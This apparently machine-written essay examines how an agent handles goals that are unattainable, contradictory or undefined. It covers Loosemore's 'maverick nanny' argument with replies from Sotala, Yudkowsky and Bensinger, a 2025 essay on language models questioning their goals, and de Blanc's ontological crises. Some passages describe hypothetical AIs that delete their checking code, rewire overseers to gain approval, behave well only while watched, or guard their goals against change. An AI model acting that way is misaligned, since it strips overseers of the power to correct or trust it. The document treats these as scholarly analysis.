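# What happens when an agent's goal contradicts what it believes

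## Goals, beliefs and three ways they can conflict

In philosophy and computer science, an agent is anything that chooses actions based on its beliefs about the world and a goal. These can conflict in three ways. An agent may learn that its goal is unachievable, that the goal contradicts itself, or that the goal concerns something that does not exist. Some writers expect an artificial agent in this position to break down or rewrite its goal. The AI researcher Richard Loosemore, for example, predicted that a superintelligent machine with a contradiction in its design would collapse. Whether they are right depends a good deal on which conflict the agent faces and how it uses its beliefs and goals to choose actions.

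Much of the discussion concerns optimisers, which are systems that pick, among the options they consider, the one that scores highest on some measure. For example, a navigation app might consider a few routes for a driver who has to be at the station by 9:00. Its world model (its representation of how things are and of what its actions would lead to) is a road map with traffic forecasts. Its utility function (a rule that gives each possible outcome a number for how much the agent prefers it) can simply assign 1 to reaching the station by 9:00 and 0 to anything else.

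Traffic is uncertain, so the app also needs credences, which are degrees of belief expressed as numbers from 0 to 1. Briggs (2014), in *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, defines the expected utility of an act as a weighted average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the probability that the act leads to it. For an act a with possible outcomes o:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × u(o)

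If the app gives the town-centre route a 0.9 chance of arriving by 9:00, that route scores 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. If the motorway scores 0.7 and the ring road 0.5, the app picks the town-centre route.

### When beliefs contradict each other

A set of statements is consistent if it is impossible to derive both a statement and its negation from it. A consistent set of beliefs therefore cannot contain both p and not-p, but a set without such a pair can still be inconsistent. For example, "the bridge is open" and "if the bridge is open, the town-centre route takes twenty minutes" together contradict "the town-centre route does not take twenty minutes". Finding this contradiction takes one step of inference, but finding one in a large database might take thousands.

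An agent's credence in a contradiction must likewise be 0 in the standard treatment of credences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* lays out this treatment, in which a proposition is the set of possibilities where it is true. "The bridge is open and the bridge is not open" is true in none of them, so it is the empty set, ∅. The agent's credence in the set of all possibilities is 1, and credences in incompatible propositions add up. Adding the empty set to the set of all possibilities leaves that set unchanged, so 1 + Cr(∅) = 1, and Cr(∅) = 0.

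An agent may still split its credence 0.6 to 0.4 between p and not-p, which is ordinary uncertainty. Its credences conflict if they add up to more than 1, as in the encyclopedia's example of 0.75 in p and 0.30 in not-p. An agent that bets by those credences will pay $75 for a ticket worth $100 if p is true, and $30 for a ticket worth $100 if p is false. The two tickets cost $105 and return $100 whether or not p is true.

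In classical logic a contradiction costs far more than five dollars. The rule known as explosion says that every statement follows from a contradiction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996), William of Soissons discovered the usual proof in the twelfth century, though it now bears the name of the logician C. I. Lewis. Let p be "the bridge is open" and let q be any statement at all, for instance "the car can fly":

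1. p (a belief)
2. not-p (another belief)
3. p or q (from 1, since an "or" statement needs only one true side)
4. q (from 3 and 2, since 2 rules out the left side)

Nothing here depends on what q says. Put in "the car cannot fly" and the same four lines prove that too.

Suppose an agent chooses by looking for a proof that an option is the best and acting on the first such proof it finds. If its beliefs contain even one contradiction, it can prove that every route is the best, and that driving into the river is too. It can also prove that each of these options is not the best. Its beliefs therefore no longer support any action over another, and what it does depends on the order in which it tries proofs.

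This can break an agent, but only one that both reasons in an explosive logic and acts on whatever it derives. People mostly do neither. In Bohr's theory of the atom, electrons orbited without radiating energy, but the theory also included Maxwell's equations, which required an orbiting electron to radiate. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out, nobody inferred every possible claim about electrons from this contradiction. Logicians have since built many paraconsistent logics, in which a contradiction does not entail every statement. One way to block that entailment is to reject the step from lines 2 and 3 to line 4, as the Cologne School did in the late fifteenth century. A logician who does this need not believe that any contradiction is true. Paraconsistent logics are useful for computers that draw inferences from stored data. Typists make mistakes and sources disagree,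 so the data can contain contradictions, and some will stay hidden because no general algorithm finds every logical falsehood. An explosive logic would turn them into spurious answers.

A rational person can arguably hold inconsistent beliefs. Someone who has written a long, careful book believes each claim in it, but also believes that the book contains an error somewhere, because long books generally do. The puzzle mostly goes away if we describe her beliefs as credences, or degrees of confidence. If the book makes 300 independent claims and she is 99% sure of each, her credence that all of them are true should be 0.99 to the power 300, or about 0.05. Her confidence in each claim is therefore consistent with being about 95% sure that the book contains a mistake.

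The navigation app is better protected from contradictions than the author because it doesn't prove theorems. If its map lists the bridge as both open and closed, the route search uses whichever entry it reaches and returns a route. The route may be bad, but the app doesn't infer every other claim from the contradiction.

### Why wanting p and believing not-p is no contradiction

At 8:30 the driver wants to be at the station and believes she is not there. This should not count as a contradiction, because anyone who wants something she does not yet have is in the same position.

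The usual explanation of how goals differ from beliefs goes back to the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who in 1957 described a man shopping from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If both lists say butter but the basket holds margarine, the shopper has bought the wrong thing and the detective has written the wrong thing down. Thompson (1998) explains in *Intention* that the detective corrects the mismatch by changing his list, while the shopper corrects it by changing what is in the basket. Philosophers now call this a difference in direction of fit. A belief should fit the world, whereas the world should come to fit a goal. In John Searle's version, as Kissine (2007) reports it, an unsatisfied belief is the fault of the believer's mind, while an unsatisfied desire is, at least from the believer's viewpoint, the fault of the world.

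The mathematics keeps the two apart in the same way. On the standard rule, called conditionalisation, an agent that learns E changes its credence in any proposition X to

Cr′(X) = Cr(X ∩ E) / Cr(E)

Suppose the driver loses her keys, and the app learns that it is 8:56 and that every route takes at least twelve minutes. The car doesn't reach the station by 9:00 in any possibility that fits this evidence, so the top of the fraction is 0, and so is the world model's new credence in an arrival by 9:00. The formula contains no u, so utility doesn't affect this credence. The utility function still assigns 1 to an arrival by 9:00. The two numbers don't conflict, because utility measures how good the outcome would be and credence measures how likely it is.

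A designer could create a real contradiction only by adding a rule that turns goals into beliefs, such as "whatever this agent aims at will happen". The agent would then believe p because it aims at p, and not-p because of the map. Explosion would be a real risk, but the added rule would be the cause.

Some philosophers reject direction of fit as a theory of what beliefs and desires are. Michael Smith proposed that a belief that p tends to disappear when the person has a perception with the content not-p, whereas a desire that p tends to endure and to push the person towards making p true. Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, reply that this cannot serve as a definition. If the perception has to amount to a belief, the definition is circular. If it is only an appearance, the belief often survives it. An experienced driver who sees what looks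 like a puddle on a hot road still believes that the road is dry. They also give an example of a desire that does not endure, in which a fan named Sue wants the 49ers to win but stops wanting this when they start losing.

The objection matters little here. Sobel and Copp grant that a desire that p clearly doesn't tend to vanish just because the person comes to believe not-p. A programmer who stores the utility function in one file and the map in another can also tell them apart without a definition of desire, though the two may be harder to separate in a system that learned both from data. Logic neither requires Sue to drop the 49ers nor forbids it, so whether a goal survives bad news depends on how the particular agent works.

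### Unattainable, contradictory and undefined goals

An unattainable goal could be true in some possible world, but not in any that the agent can bring about. For example, if it is 8:56 and the drive to the station takes twelve minutes, a driver can't get there by 9:00, but one who had left earlier would have. Whether a goal is attainable therefore always depends on the agent and its means, and one planner may easily reach a goal that another can't. *Reachable Global Optimization in AI Systems* (2026) makes this point about tool-using software agents, which search only over the sequences of actions they can reach, a set that shrinks with tool failures, invalid actions and memory limits.

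A contradictory goal cannot be true in any possible world, because its conditions exclude each other. An example is "Make this trip once, and arrive both before 9:00 and after 9:30." The credence of 0 in the unattainable goal was based on a map and a clock, either of which could be wrong, but the contradictory goal is impossible whatever a map or clock shows.

The effect of such a goal depends on how the designer writes it down. A utility function that assigns 1 only if both conditions hold can never reach 1. One that assigns 1 to an early arrival and 1 to a late arrival, then adds them, contains no contradiction. The app can score 1 either way, so it will pick whichever arrival it is surer of achieving. People often have goals of this additive kind, keeping two desires that they know conflict.

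An undefined goal is one stated in terms that match nothing in the agent's current world model. Suppose the utility function refers to the station as map entry 4417, and an update delivers a new map with no entry 4417. "The car is at 4417 by 9:00" is then neither true nor false, because the update has changed the app's ontology, meaning the kinds of things and states that its world model contains. The boundary between undefined and unattainable goals can be unclear. A chemist who once hoped to extract phlogiston, the substance that early chemists thought burning things gave off, can say in modern terms that there is none to extract, so the goal is certain to fail. The app can't represent what its goal referred to, so it can't even conclude that the goal will fail.

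### What an expected-utility maximiser does in each case

In the third book of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle remarked that it makes sense to wish for something impossible, such as immortality, but that anyone who claimed to choose it would seem silly. We wish for a goal and choose the means to reach it. Optimisers have the same division built in. A navigation app given the goal "arrive by 9:00" chooses from a list of routes the car can drive. If none of them arrives by 9:00, that affects only the routes' scores.

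At 8:56 each route has a probability of 0 of success, so each scores 0 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 0. Staying parked also scores 0. Giving the goal more weight does not help, since a thousand times zero is zero. The options would also tie if failure counted as −1, because each would then score −1. The rule "take the act with the highest expected utility" now permits every option, so the choice depends on something else, such as a random draw or the order of the list. For example, if the app uses Python's built-in function for finding a maximum, which returns the first of several tied items, and the motorway is listed first, the app sends the driver down the motorway.

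Few real utility functions are this bare. Suppose that each euro of fuel, tolls and parking subtracts 0.01.

| Option | Chance of success at 8:30 | Cost | Score at 8:30 | Score at 8:56 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 0.7 | €6 | 0.64 | −0.06 |
| Ring road | 0.5 | €3 | 0.47 | −0.03 |
| Town centre | 0.9 | €4 | 0.86 | −0.04 |
| Stay parked | 0 | €0 | 0 | 0 |

At 8:30 the costs barely affect the scores, and the town centre still wins. At 8:56 only the costs affect the scores, so the app picks the cheapest option, which is to leave the car where it is. An observer might say that the app has given up, though none of its code deals with giving up. If parking cost €5, staying put would score −0.05, and the app would send the driver round the ring road to a train she cannot catch.

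A contradictory goal leads to the same arithmetic, because an agent that has noticed the contradiction gives the goal credence 0 under every action. The probability rules require credence 0 for every logical falsehood, however well hidden, and no real agent can meet that requirement. Certainty also matters in both cases, since even a tiny remaining credence in the goal can break the tie between actions.

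If the goal is undefined, the app can't calculate the sum, because the formula requires u(o) and u(o) has no value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes preference as a comparative attitude, in which preferring A to B means taking A to be more desirable or choice-worthy. Two tied scores of 0 can still be compared, and the result is indifference, but no comparison is possible when both scores are missing. Depending on how the app was coded, it may then halt with an error or treat the missing numbers as 0, which produces a tie again.

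### What "collapse" could mean

A prediction that an agent will collapse could mean that it stops. A program that halts on an undefined goal fits this description. The app that stays parked because parking is free looks the same from the outside, although nothing in it has gone wrong. The difference appears when the driver types in a new destination, because the parked app plans a route at once and the halted program does not respond.

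Collapse could also mean acting arbitrarily. Ties and explosion both cause this, but only explosion, where the agent can prove every statement, destroys the world model and leaves the agent unable to pursue any goal. After a tie, the app's world model is intact, and the app could immediately use it for another goal.

Or the agent might rewrite its goal. Suppose one of its options is to replace its utility function. The agent scores that option with its current utility function, so rewriting scores 0 like everything else, or slightly less if it takes effort. The conflict alone gives the agent no reason to rewrite. It would do so only if the tie-break picked that option or a designer had added a separate rule for dropping hopeless goals. A driver who gives up on the 9:00 train and tries for the 9:30 usually does so because she has a further aim, such as being at work by ten, but the app's utility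 function contains no such aim.

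## The argument that a contradictory superintelligence would break down

In 2012 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in the *New Yorker* that an all-powerful computer built to maximise human pleasure might put everyone on a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical involved in reward. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, published a similar story about a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) that rewires people's brains so that they are happiest sitting quietly in jars. In both stories the machine follows its programming but produces a result its programmers didn't want.

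Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, argued that such machines make no sense. A system that clever would know the plan was a mistake, and if its design made it go ahead anyway, the contradiction would be so serious that the system would either break down or rebuild itself. If he is right, a class of warnings about AI is wrong, and a contradiction in an AI's design works as a kind of safety device.

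### The doctrine of logical infallibility

Loosemore thinks these stories assume one particular design, which he calls Canonical Logical AI. Such a system stores its knowledge as statements with degrees of truth, draws inferences from them and writes its goals in the same form. It acts to maximise expected utility. According to Loosemore, the people who tell the stories also assume that once the system reaches a conclusion, it never rechecks its reasoning, whatever it learns from the wider context. He calls this assumption the doctrine of logical infallibility. The doctrine still allows the conclusion to be uncertain, such as "probably rain".

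His argument then goes roughly as follows:

1. A superintelligent AI knows that its own reasoning is fallible.
2. Its design makes it act as if its conclusions were infallible.
3. No coherent, intelligent system could tolerate the contradiction between 1 and 2.
4. So the AI will break down, or redesign itself to get rid of the doctrine.
5. The redesigned AI will take as much context into account as it can, and will protect the code that checks its plans against its programmers' intentions. It will therefore be safe.

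The first premise is hard to dispute. Abstract concepts have unclear boundaries, new information overturns old, and probabilities contain errors. A system with limited time also has to cut its searches short, which sometimes changes the answer. A superintelligence would know all this, since its engineers do.

Step 4 makes two predictions that can't both be true of the same machine. In one passage, the machine notices the conflict on its first day and will "promptly blow a logical fuse". In the paper's conclusion, it instead redesigns itself, which it couldn't do if it had already broken down. It becomes what Loosemore calls a swarm relaxation intelligence, in which many small components adjust to each other until they satisfy as many weak constraints as possible, and no single goal statement controls the system. He counts the seven billion human beings as existing examples.

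Loosemore dropped the line about the fuse in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a longer version that readers of the online forum LessWrong were discussing by May 2015. He still expected the contradiction to paralyse such an AI before it became intelligent enough to threaten humanity, but he softened the abstract, so that the AI now makes itself less unstable and "(probably) safer". The AI also does less of the repair alone, because engineers recruit it to help with its redesign, and it points out the contradiction long before anyone gives it access to dopamine. But he concluded as strongly as before that even the worst-designed logical AI will "never" turn into the nanny, because every plan must finally pass the checking code.

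The LessWrong version also gives a reason for premise 3, which is that a massive contradiction at the core of a logical reasoning system will spread irrationality through its knowledge until the system fails. This is a loose description of explosion, which can only start from a contradiction among beliefs. So the reason applies only if the nanny's beliefs contradict each other.

### Acting on a conclusion without believing it infallible

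A goalkeeper facing a penalty thinks there is a 60% chance that the ball will go left. She dives left with her whole body, just as she would if she were certain, because diving 60% of the way would be useless. She still thinks there is a 40% chance that the ball will go right, and her dive doesn't contradict that belief. Similarly, an expected-utility maximiser ranks its options using credences that already account for the chance that it is wrong, and then carries out the top option in full.

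Premises 1 and 2 contradict each other only if the AI also believes "my conclusions are always right". Loosemore argued in the comments that the AI holds this belief implicitly, because it acts as though its planner were always right. But by that standard, the goalkeeper implicitly believes that every penalty goes where she dives.

A commenter asked him whether he meant that the AI might do foolish things because it thinks they are correct, or that it might realise they are foolish and do them anyway. He answered that he meant something very close to the second. This makes his case harder to argue, because an AI that recognises a foolish plan as foolish has good beliefs that don't control what it does. Similarly, somebody with hiccups knows that hiccuping achieves nothing, but this knowledge doesn't contradict the hiccups or stop them.

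It is also doubtful that Loosemore's opponents held the doctrine. His best evidence is a 2012 paper in which Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm describe a "Golem Genie" that, as he quotes them, "recognizes only precise specifications of rules and values". He reads this as a clear statement of infallibility. But the passage is about which rules and values the genie follows, and a genie could follow them while doubting all its factual conclusions. One commenter suggested "goal infallibility" as a better name. In reply to the charge that nobody believed the doctrine, Loosemore reported that Steve Omohundro, whose 2008 paper on the drives of AI systems he also attacks, had agreed in conversation that it was implicit in the kinds of AI they were all discussing. It isn't clear from this which version of the doctrine Omohundro had in mind.

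The LessWrong essay has a better argument, which doesn't need a contradiction. Loosemore sees no reason to suppose that an AI that ignores overwhelming evidence that the dopamine plan is a mistake would have done this only once. It would have ignored such evidence throughout its development, and so would never have become superintelligent.

Sotala (2015), in *Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses*, explains the point with a series of tests. Programmers ask an AI to put a red block on a green one, then to turn off the lights, then to write a sonnet and defend its choice of words. Each task requires the AI to know a lot about what the programmers have in mind. An AI bad enough at this to interpret "make people happy" as "put them on drips" would have failed much earlier, perhaps by writing a sonnet when asked to move a block. Sotala accepts this as a fair criticism of the standard thought experiments.

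The tests also help Loosemore answer the charge that he wins by definition, merely declaring that no *true* superintelligence would make such a mistake. He replied that the charge fails if there are substantive grounds for separating two categories of system. The tests supply such grounds only against a machine that misunderstands people, because a machine that understands people perfectly but has a different goal would pass them.

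### The gardener and the flamethrower

In the comments on his LessWrong essay, Loosemore replaced the nanny with a gardener. A superintelligent AI has the goal of picking strawberries, and its planning mechanism concludes with certainty that it must use a flamethrower. The AI predicts that the strawberries will arrive in the kitchen as smears of charcoal, and it can hear the people there protesting. Because it knows its own design, it also knows that its programming is bad and that it will carry out the plan anyway. In this example, the contradiction is supposed to be between the plan and everything the AI knows about strawberries.

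But it is hard to find a contradiction in what the gardener believes. It believes that the flame will take the strawberries off the plants and burn them, that the cooks wanted them fresh, and that the programmers wrote the goal badly. All of this can be true at once. Another commenter asked what was *logically* wrong with getting strawberries off a plant by burning them, and the answer seems to be nothing.

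Whether the plan conflicts with anything depends on the AI's exact goal, which the example doesn't specify. The details of the AI's twisted reasoning matter a good deal, though Loosemore, who conceded that he had made the example up quickly, thought they didn't. Suppose the AI starts with a badly mistaken credence of 0.9 that cooks will be content with charcoal, and then the cooks start shouting. If discontented cooks are fifty times as likely to shout as contented ones, the odds that they are content drop from 9:1 to 9:50, and the credence drops to 9/59, or about 0.15. Any competent AI would make this update, whatever its goal. The table shows how the update affects its choice, with a utility of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and with invented numbers for the other probabilities.

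| Goal in the code | Flamethrower, before the shouting | Flamethrower, after | Picking by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strawberries off the plants and in the kitchen, in any condition | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Contented cooks | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| Edible strawberries in the kitchen | 0 | 0 | 0.95 |

With the first goal, the AI burns the strawberries even after learning that the cooks are unhappy, because its utility function has no term for cooks and their unhappiness doesn't make fire less effective at removing fruit from plants. With the second goal, the AI puts down the flamethrower when it learns the same thing. Neither AI has contradicted itself, because a goal has the opposite direction of fit from a belief, so it is not a claim about strawberries that the facts could refute.

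The third goal is the one most relevant to Loosemore's argument. He stipulates that the planner is certain the flamethrower will work, while the rest of the system predicts that it will turn the fruit to charcoal. If the goal is edible fruit, the AI believes both that the plan will succeed and that it will fail, which is a real contradiction. An ordinary expected-utility maximiser can't easily get into this state, because it scores each plan using its world model. But engineers could build a planner that makes its own predictions, and these might conflict with the world model's.

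### Which part of the machine would object?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had already answered arguments of this type in 2011. As Loosemore quotes him, a real program contains nobody who receives the code as instructions and can refuse them. If some part of the AI is going to object to the goal, the programmers have to write that part too. Yet even competent programmers tend to imagine an AI as a ghost in the machine, with its own character, that reads over the code and may decide not to follow it.

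Loosemore replied that they could easily do so, by adding code that checks the AI's plans against what the programmers say they intended. Yudkowsky had called this "an extremely good idea" but warned that it could also go wrong. An AI whose preference is to maximise the programmers' satisfaction with the code might do best by rewiring their brains. Loosemore finds it odd that an AI that is supposed to check with the programmers before acting would rewire them before asking.

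Both have a point, because they are describing different programs. If the check is a veto, no plan can run without approval from the programmers as they are now, including a plan to rewire them. If approval is instead a quantity that the AI tries to increase, rewiring the programmers may be the best way to increase it. The veto looks much safer, though someone still has to define what counts as a plan and as approval. The veto works because someone built it in, whether or not the AI's beliefs contain a contradiction.

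The best-known short form of the objection is the title of Rob Bensinger's 2013 essay, "The genie knows, but doesn't care". A superintelligent genie may know exactly what people meant by a wish, but that knowledge changes what it does only if its goal refers to what they meant. A commenter on Loosemore's essay made the same point. Suppose the programmers tell the AI to maximise B001, their flawed definition of benevolence, and the AI works out that they would have preferred B002. The commenter asked why a machine programmed to maximise B001 would rewrite itself to maximise B002. Loosemore answered that this only repeats the standard position, which he said his paper shows to be incoherent. But the paper doesn't contain the mechanism the commenter asked for.

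Another commenter argued that for an AI to report that its goal is inconsistent with its world model, some piece of code has to read both and compare them. Programmers could presumably write that code, but the AI would also have to side with its knowledge against its goal. If it found a function called "programmersSatisfied" in its own code, it might notice that maximising this function won't satisfy the programmers. It might also ignore the name, or conclude that the function specifies exactly what satisfies them.

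A defender of Loosemore in the thread argued that the critics were assuming a design of their own, which stores goals separately from knowledge. According to the defender, a system that keeps everything together and constantly updates it will discover a contradiction unless the designers deliberately keep the contradiction hidden. This seems right, and it suggests a case where Loosemore's argument works. Suppose the nanny's goal is the sentence "make people happy", and it looks up the meaning of "happy" in its general knowledge. It finds a definition the programmers typed in, which says that anyone with enough dopamine is happy. It also finds, from reading and talking to people, that someone on a drip against their will is not happy. Once the nanny considers such a person, it has two contradictory beliefs.

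The argument works for an AI that looks up its goal in its own beliefs, for one whose planner makes separate predictions, and for one that explicitly believes it is never wrong. If any of these reasons in an explosive logic and acts on what it proves, it could do anything. With a less fragile logic, it has to give up one of the conflicting beliefs, and the contradiction doesn't determine which. The nanny might drop the programmers' definition, or keep it and decide that the people on drips are happy without realising it.

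### From repaired to safe

Loosemore says explicitly that if the AI repaired itself, it would do so because it predicted trouble for its own stability, not because it shared human values. Safety would be a side effect, so he needs the further premise that an AI with the most stable design would also pursue what people want.

This is a large premise, and it is hard to see what supports it. A nanny that gave up the doctrine of infallibility might start to doubt its conclusions, consult anaesthetists and double-check its doses. It would then run a better dopamine programme. And if the conflict is between the goal and the checking code, the AI could end it by deleting the checking code. An AI that is free to choose between changing the goal and deleting the code will compare them using its current utility function, which rewards dopamine, so it will prefer the deletion. Bensinger makes the general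 point in his essay that something has to determine how an AI modifies itself. If the original goal determines it, the repair will serve that goal.

Taking more context into account doesn't guarantee good behaviour either. Loosemore's own examples of swarm relaxation are human beings, and a successful fraudster is extremely sensitive to context. Sotala describes talking to someone very high on the psychopathy spectrum who believed until a rather late age that people cried as a deliberate strategy for getting sympathy, yet had been socially successful, even charismatic. An AI might likewise pass every test of understanding without having the values its testers hoped for. It might also learn that good behaviour benefits it while humans can hold it to account, and stop behaving well once they can't.

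Sotala thinks the dopamine story shows that an AI can do harm just by being indifferent to some of what people care about. He does not think it shows that engineers who try to make an AI care are likely to fail. He defends only the weaker claim that human values are harder for an AI to learn and internalise than most other concepts. He expected that some of humanity's brightest minds could probably solve the problem if they were careful.

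The good outcome Loosemore describes is more plausible if the programmers give the AI a goal that refers to their intentions, such as "do what we meant". The AI would then have a reason to correct a misreading as soon as it discovered one. But like the gardener who wants contented cooks, it would just be learning something and choosing a different plan. This involves no contradiction, and the AI would not need to redesign itself.

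### Language models that examine their own goals

Most of the machines in this debate have a goal that somebody wrote down, although Yudkowsky also discussed an AI that learns to recognise happiness from labelled pictures. Today's language models get whatever goals they have from training, not from a line of code that says "make people happy". They are neural networks, so they are closer to Loosemore's preferred design, swarm relaxation, than to Canonical Logical AI, although they don't work quite as he described. He expected swarm relaxation systems to be inherently stable.

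*LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default* (2025) gives reasons to think that language models may come to question their own goals. Its example is SuperClaude, an imaginary successor to the AI company Anthropic's Claude models that handles long tasks, remembers some of its conclusions and starts out helpful, harmless and honest. While evaluating a product, SuperClaude finishes sorting the reviews and asks itself why it was sorting them. The answer is that the user wanted an evaluation. Normally it would then hand over the results. But its training has rewarded it for checking what each subgoal is for, and one day it might also ask why it does what users want.

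SuperClaude's top-level goals are implicit in its network weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusted, and it has only a vague idea of what they are. It has a practical reason to investigate, because an agent that misunderstands its goal is likely to fail at it. It may conclude that its goal is to follow instructions. It may also decide that "helpfulness" means acting on whatever text came before, so that it can write the text itself and doesn't need humans. Or it may decide that harmlessness matters most and that people should be forced to be safe. To work this out, it might consider how its values would apply if it ran the world, a situation very unlike those in its training. Once it has settled on a goal, it might try to protect that goal from later changes, since an agent that lets its goal change may never achieve the original one.

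The author expects misalignment by default, because the model's goals have many plausible readings and the intended one would have to be more likely than all the others combined. The author admits that this count is very inexact. Listing more readings doesn't make each one more likely, and training may have heavily favoured the intended one. The author also discusses training models not to ask such questions and monitoring their written reasoning, but suspects that both would only delay the problem.

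There is little evidence so far. As of September 2025, the author had found no experiment that directly tested what happens when a model reasons about its goals. The essay includes one long conversation with Claude Opus 4.1, which could produce many of the arguments itself but needed a lot of prompting to explore them in depth.

Loosemore's AI knows exactly what its goal is and finds that it clashes with everything else it knows, whereas SuperClaude can have perfectly consistent beliefs and still not know exactly what its goal is. *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default* agrees with Loosemore's critics about agents whose goals are clear. An agent that wants to fetch coffee gains nothing by questioning that goal, because it won't fetch the coffee if it decides to do something else. SuperClaude's goal is unclear because too many things match it, unlike a missing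 map entry, which is simply undefined. Loosemore thinks self-examination will make a dangerous AI safe, while the 2025 essay warns that it could make a well-behaved one dangerous.

Still, SuperClaude needs some standard for choosing between the readings, which has to come from its training. If it aims at what its developers meant, it will treat evidence about their intentions as relevant, and thinking harder should bring it closer to what they meant. If it prefers the simplest reading, or the one that best fits its past behaviour, it could settle on one very different from what they meant.

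## A robot whose goal no longer matches its map of the world

SuperClaude's goal is vague from the start, but a clear goal can also become undefined when the agent adopts a better model of the world. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent that has learned classical physics and has to keep a region of space at a particular temperature. Temperature depends on how atoms move, so the agent's utility function depends on atoms. If the agent then switches to quantum physics, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and its new model may not contain them at all. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis. The agent can't plan until it gives the goal a meaning in the new model.

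The robot may crash. Wei Dai (2012), in *Ontological Crisis in Humans*, imagines a robot that collects loose change around its owner's house. Its world model consists of everyday objects with shapes and colours, until a prankster upgrades it to particle physics. The utility function takes a list of household objects as input, so it returns an error when it is given something else, and the robot stops. The robot crashes because it has no rule for applying its unchanged goal to its new, more accurate beliefs, not because the goal contradicts them.

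### The corridor with an extra location

De Blanc tried to supply such a rule and tested it on a robot in a corridor. The robot believes the corridor has four locations, and it wants to stand at the right end, so its utility function assigns 1 to location 4 and 0 to the others. It can step left or right, and if it tries to walk past an end it stays where it is. It can sense only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. Then it learns that the corridor has five locations.

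Reusing the old numbers would send the robot to location 4, one step short of the end, but only because of how someone happened to number the locations. Most people would probably send it to the right end. De Blanc grants that stopping one step short is just about plausible, since the corridor is longer than the robot expected. To settle the matter by calculation, he looks for a function φ that translates each new state x into old states, and gives x the utility of its translation:

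U′(x) = U(φ(x))

φ can divide a new state among several old ones, with probabilities that add up to 1. U′(x) is then the average of their utilities, weighted by those probabilities.

De Blanc wants φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the names of their states. If the structures are identical, φ should match the models state for state. He therefore also looks for a function in the other direction, which he writes φ⁻¹ although it may not be a true inverse, and checks how well each model can replace the other. For example, one can predict the result of a step to the right in the new corridor by translating the robot's location into locations in the old model, taking the step there and translating the result back. The closer this comes to the new model's prediction, the better the translation. Both models should also predict the same sensor readings.

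In symbols, T₀ᵃ and T₁ᵃ are tables of the probabilities of where action a leads in the old and new models, and A₀ and A₁ are tables of what the sensors report in each state. The method chooses φ and φ⁻¹ to minimise this total:

Σₐ [D(T₁ᵃ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ᵃφ) + D(T₀ᵃ ‖ φT₁ᵃφ⁻¹)] + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

The sensor terms above follow de Blanc's description in words, because the paper's printed formula has an extra factor in each sensor term that gives the tables the wrong sizes to multiply. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, added up over all the states. This divergence measures how badly one probability distribution approximates another. For a true distribution P and an approximation Q, it is Σ P(i) × ln(P(i)/Q(i)), which is 0 if they match.

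Suppose φ divided the new right end equally between the old right end and its neighbour. At the new right end, the new model gives the sensor reading "right end" a probability of 1, but the translation gives it only 0.5, which adds ln(1/0.5), or about 0.69, to the total. Translating the new right end entirely into the old one adds nothing. The sensor terms therefore determine how φ translates both ends of the corridor, and the movement terms determine how it translates the positions between them.

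De Blanc used hill climbing, in which a program starts from random values and keeps making small changes that reduce the total. The search can stop before it reaches the lowest possible total, so he ran it ten times and kept the best result. The table shows the resulting utilities for his goal and for a different goal, under which the robot prefers to be further right.

| New location | Translation into old locations | Utility if the goal is the right end | Utility if it was the old location's number |
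|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 (0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 | about 2.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 4 |

Only the new right end has a utility of 1, so the robot walks there. The translation would predict movement poorly. A step right from the middle location, when translated into the old model and back, has a probability of about 0.5 of reaching the right end and only 0.36 of reaching location 4, where the robot is certain to end up. This doesn't affect the robot's plans, because it makes them with the new model and uses φ only for the utilities.

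De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states, takes too much computation for large ones, and assumes that the robot keeps the same sensors and motors. In practice, he would want the programmers' utility function translated into every ontology the robot might adopt before the robot is turned on.

Translation can also lose detail. Suppose the robot prefers to be further right and its new map has forty locations instead of four. If φ sends each block of ten to one old location, the last ten all have a utility of 4, and the robot has no reason to go beyond the first of them. Dividing each new location between neighbouring old ones can smooth out these steps, as it does for the middle of the corridor. Otherwise the designers have to add a preference for some utility functions over others, such as smooth or simple ones. They may need such a preference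 anyway if the robot discovers something new. If a robot is cautious about using up its battery and then finds that it also has a fuel tank, its old utility function doesn't determine how cautious to be about fuel.

Often the robot won't need to search for φ, because the evidence for the new map also shows how the two maps are related. For example, a robot that discovers the fifth location by walking the corridor knows where that location is. Special relativity showed physicists that their old way of combining velocities was wrong, and also how to combine them correctly. A search is most useful when the evidence doesn't show how the maps are related, but in that case there may be no φ to find.

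### Ghosts, witches and a missing sister

In *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth asks what an AI should do for someone who values the happiness of ghosts if there are no ghosts. The person wants the ghosts to be happy, not just to believe that they are. Wentworth wants a method that can determine whether a concept in someone's world model corresponds to anything and, if so, to what. De Blanc's method assumes that it corresponds to something. The probabilities for each new state must add up to 1 across the old states, so the method can't answer "none of them".

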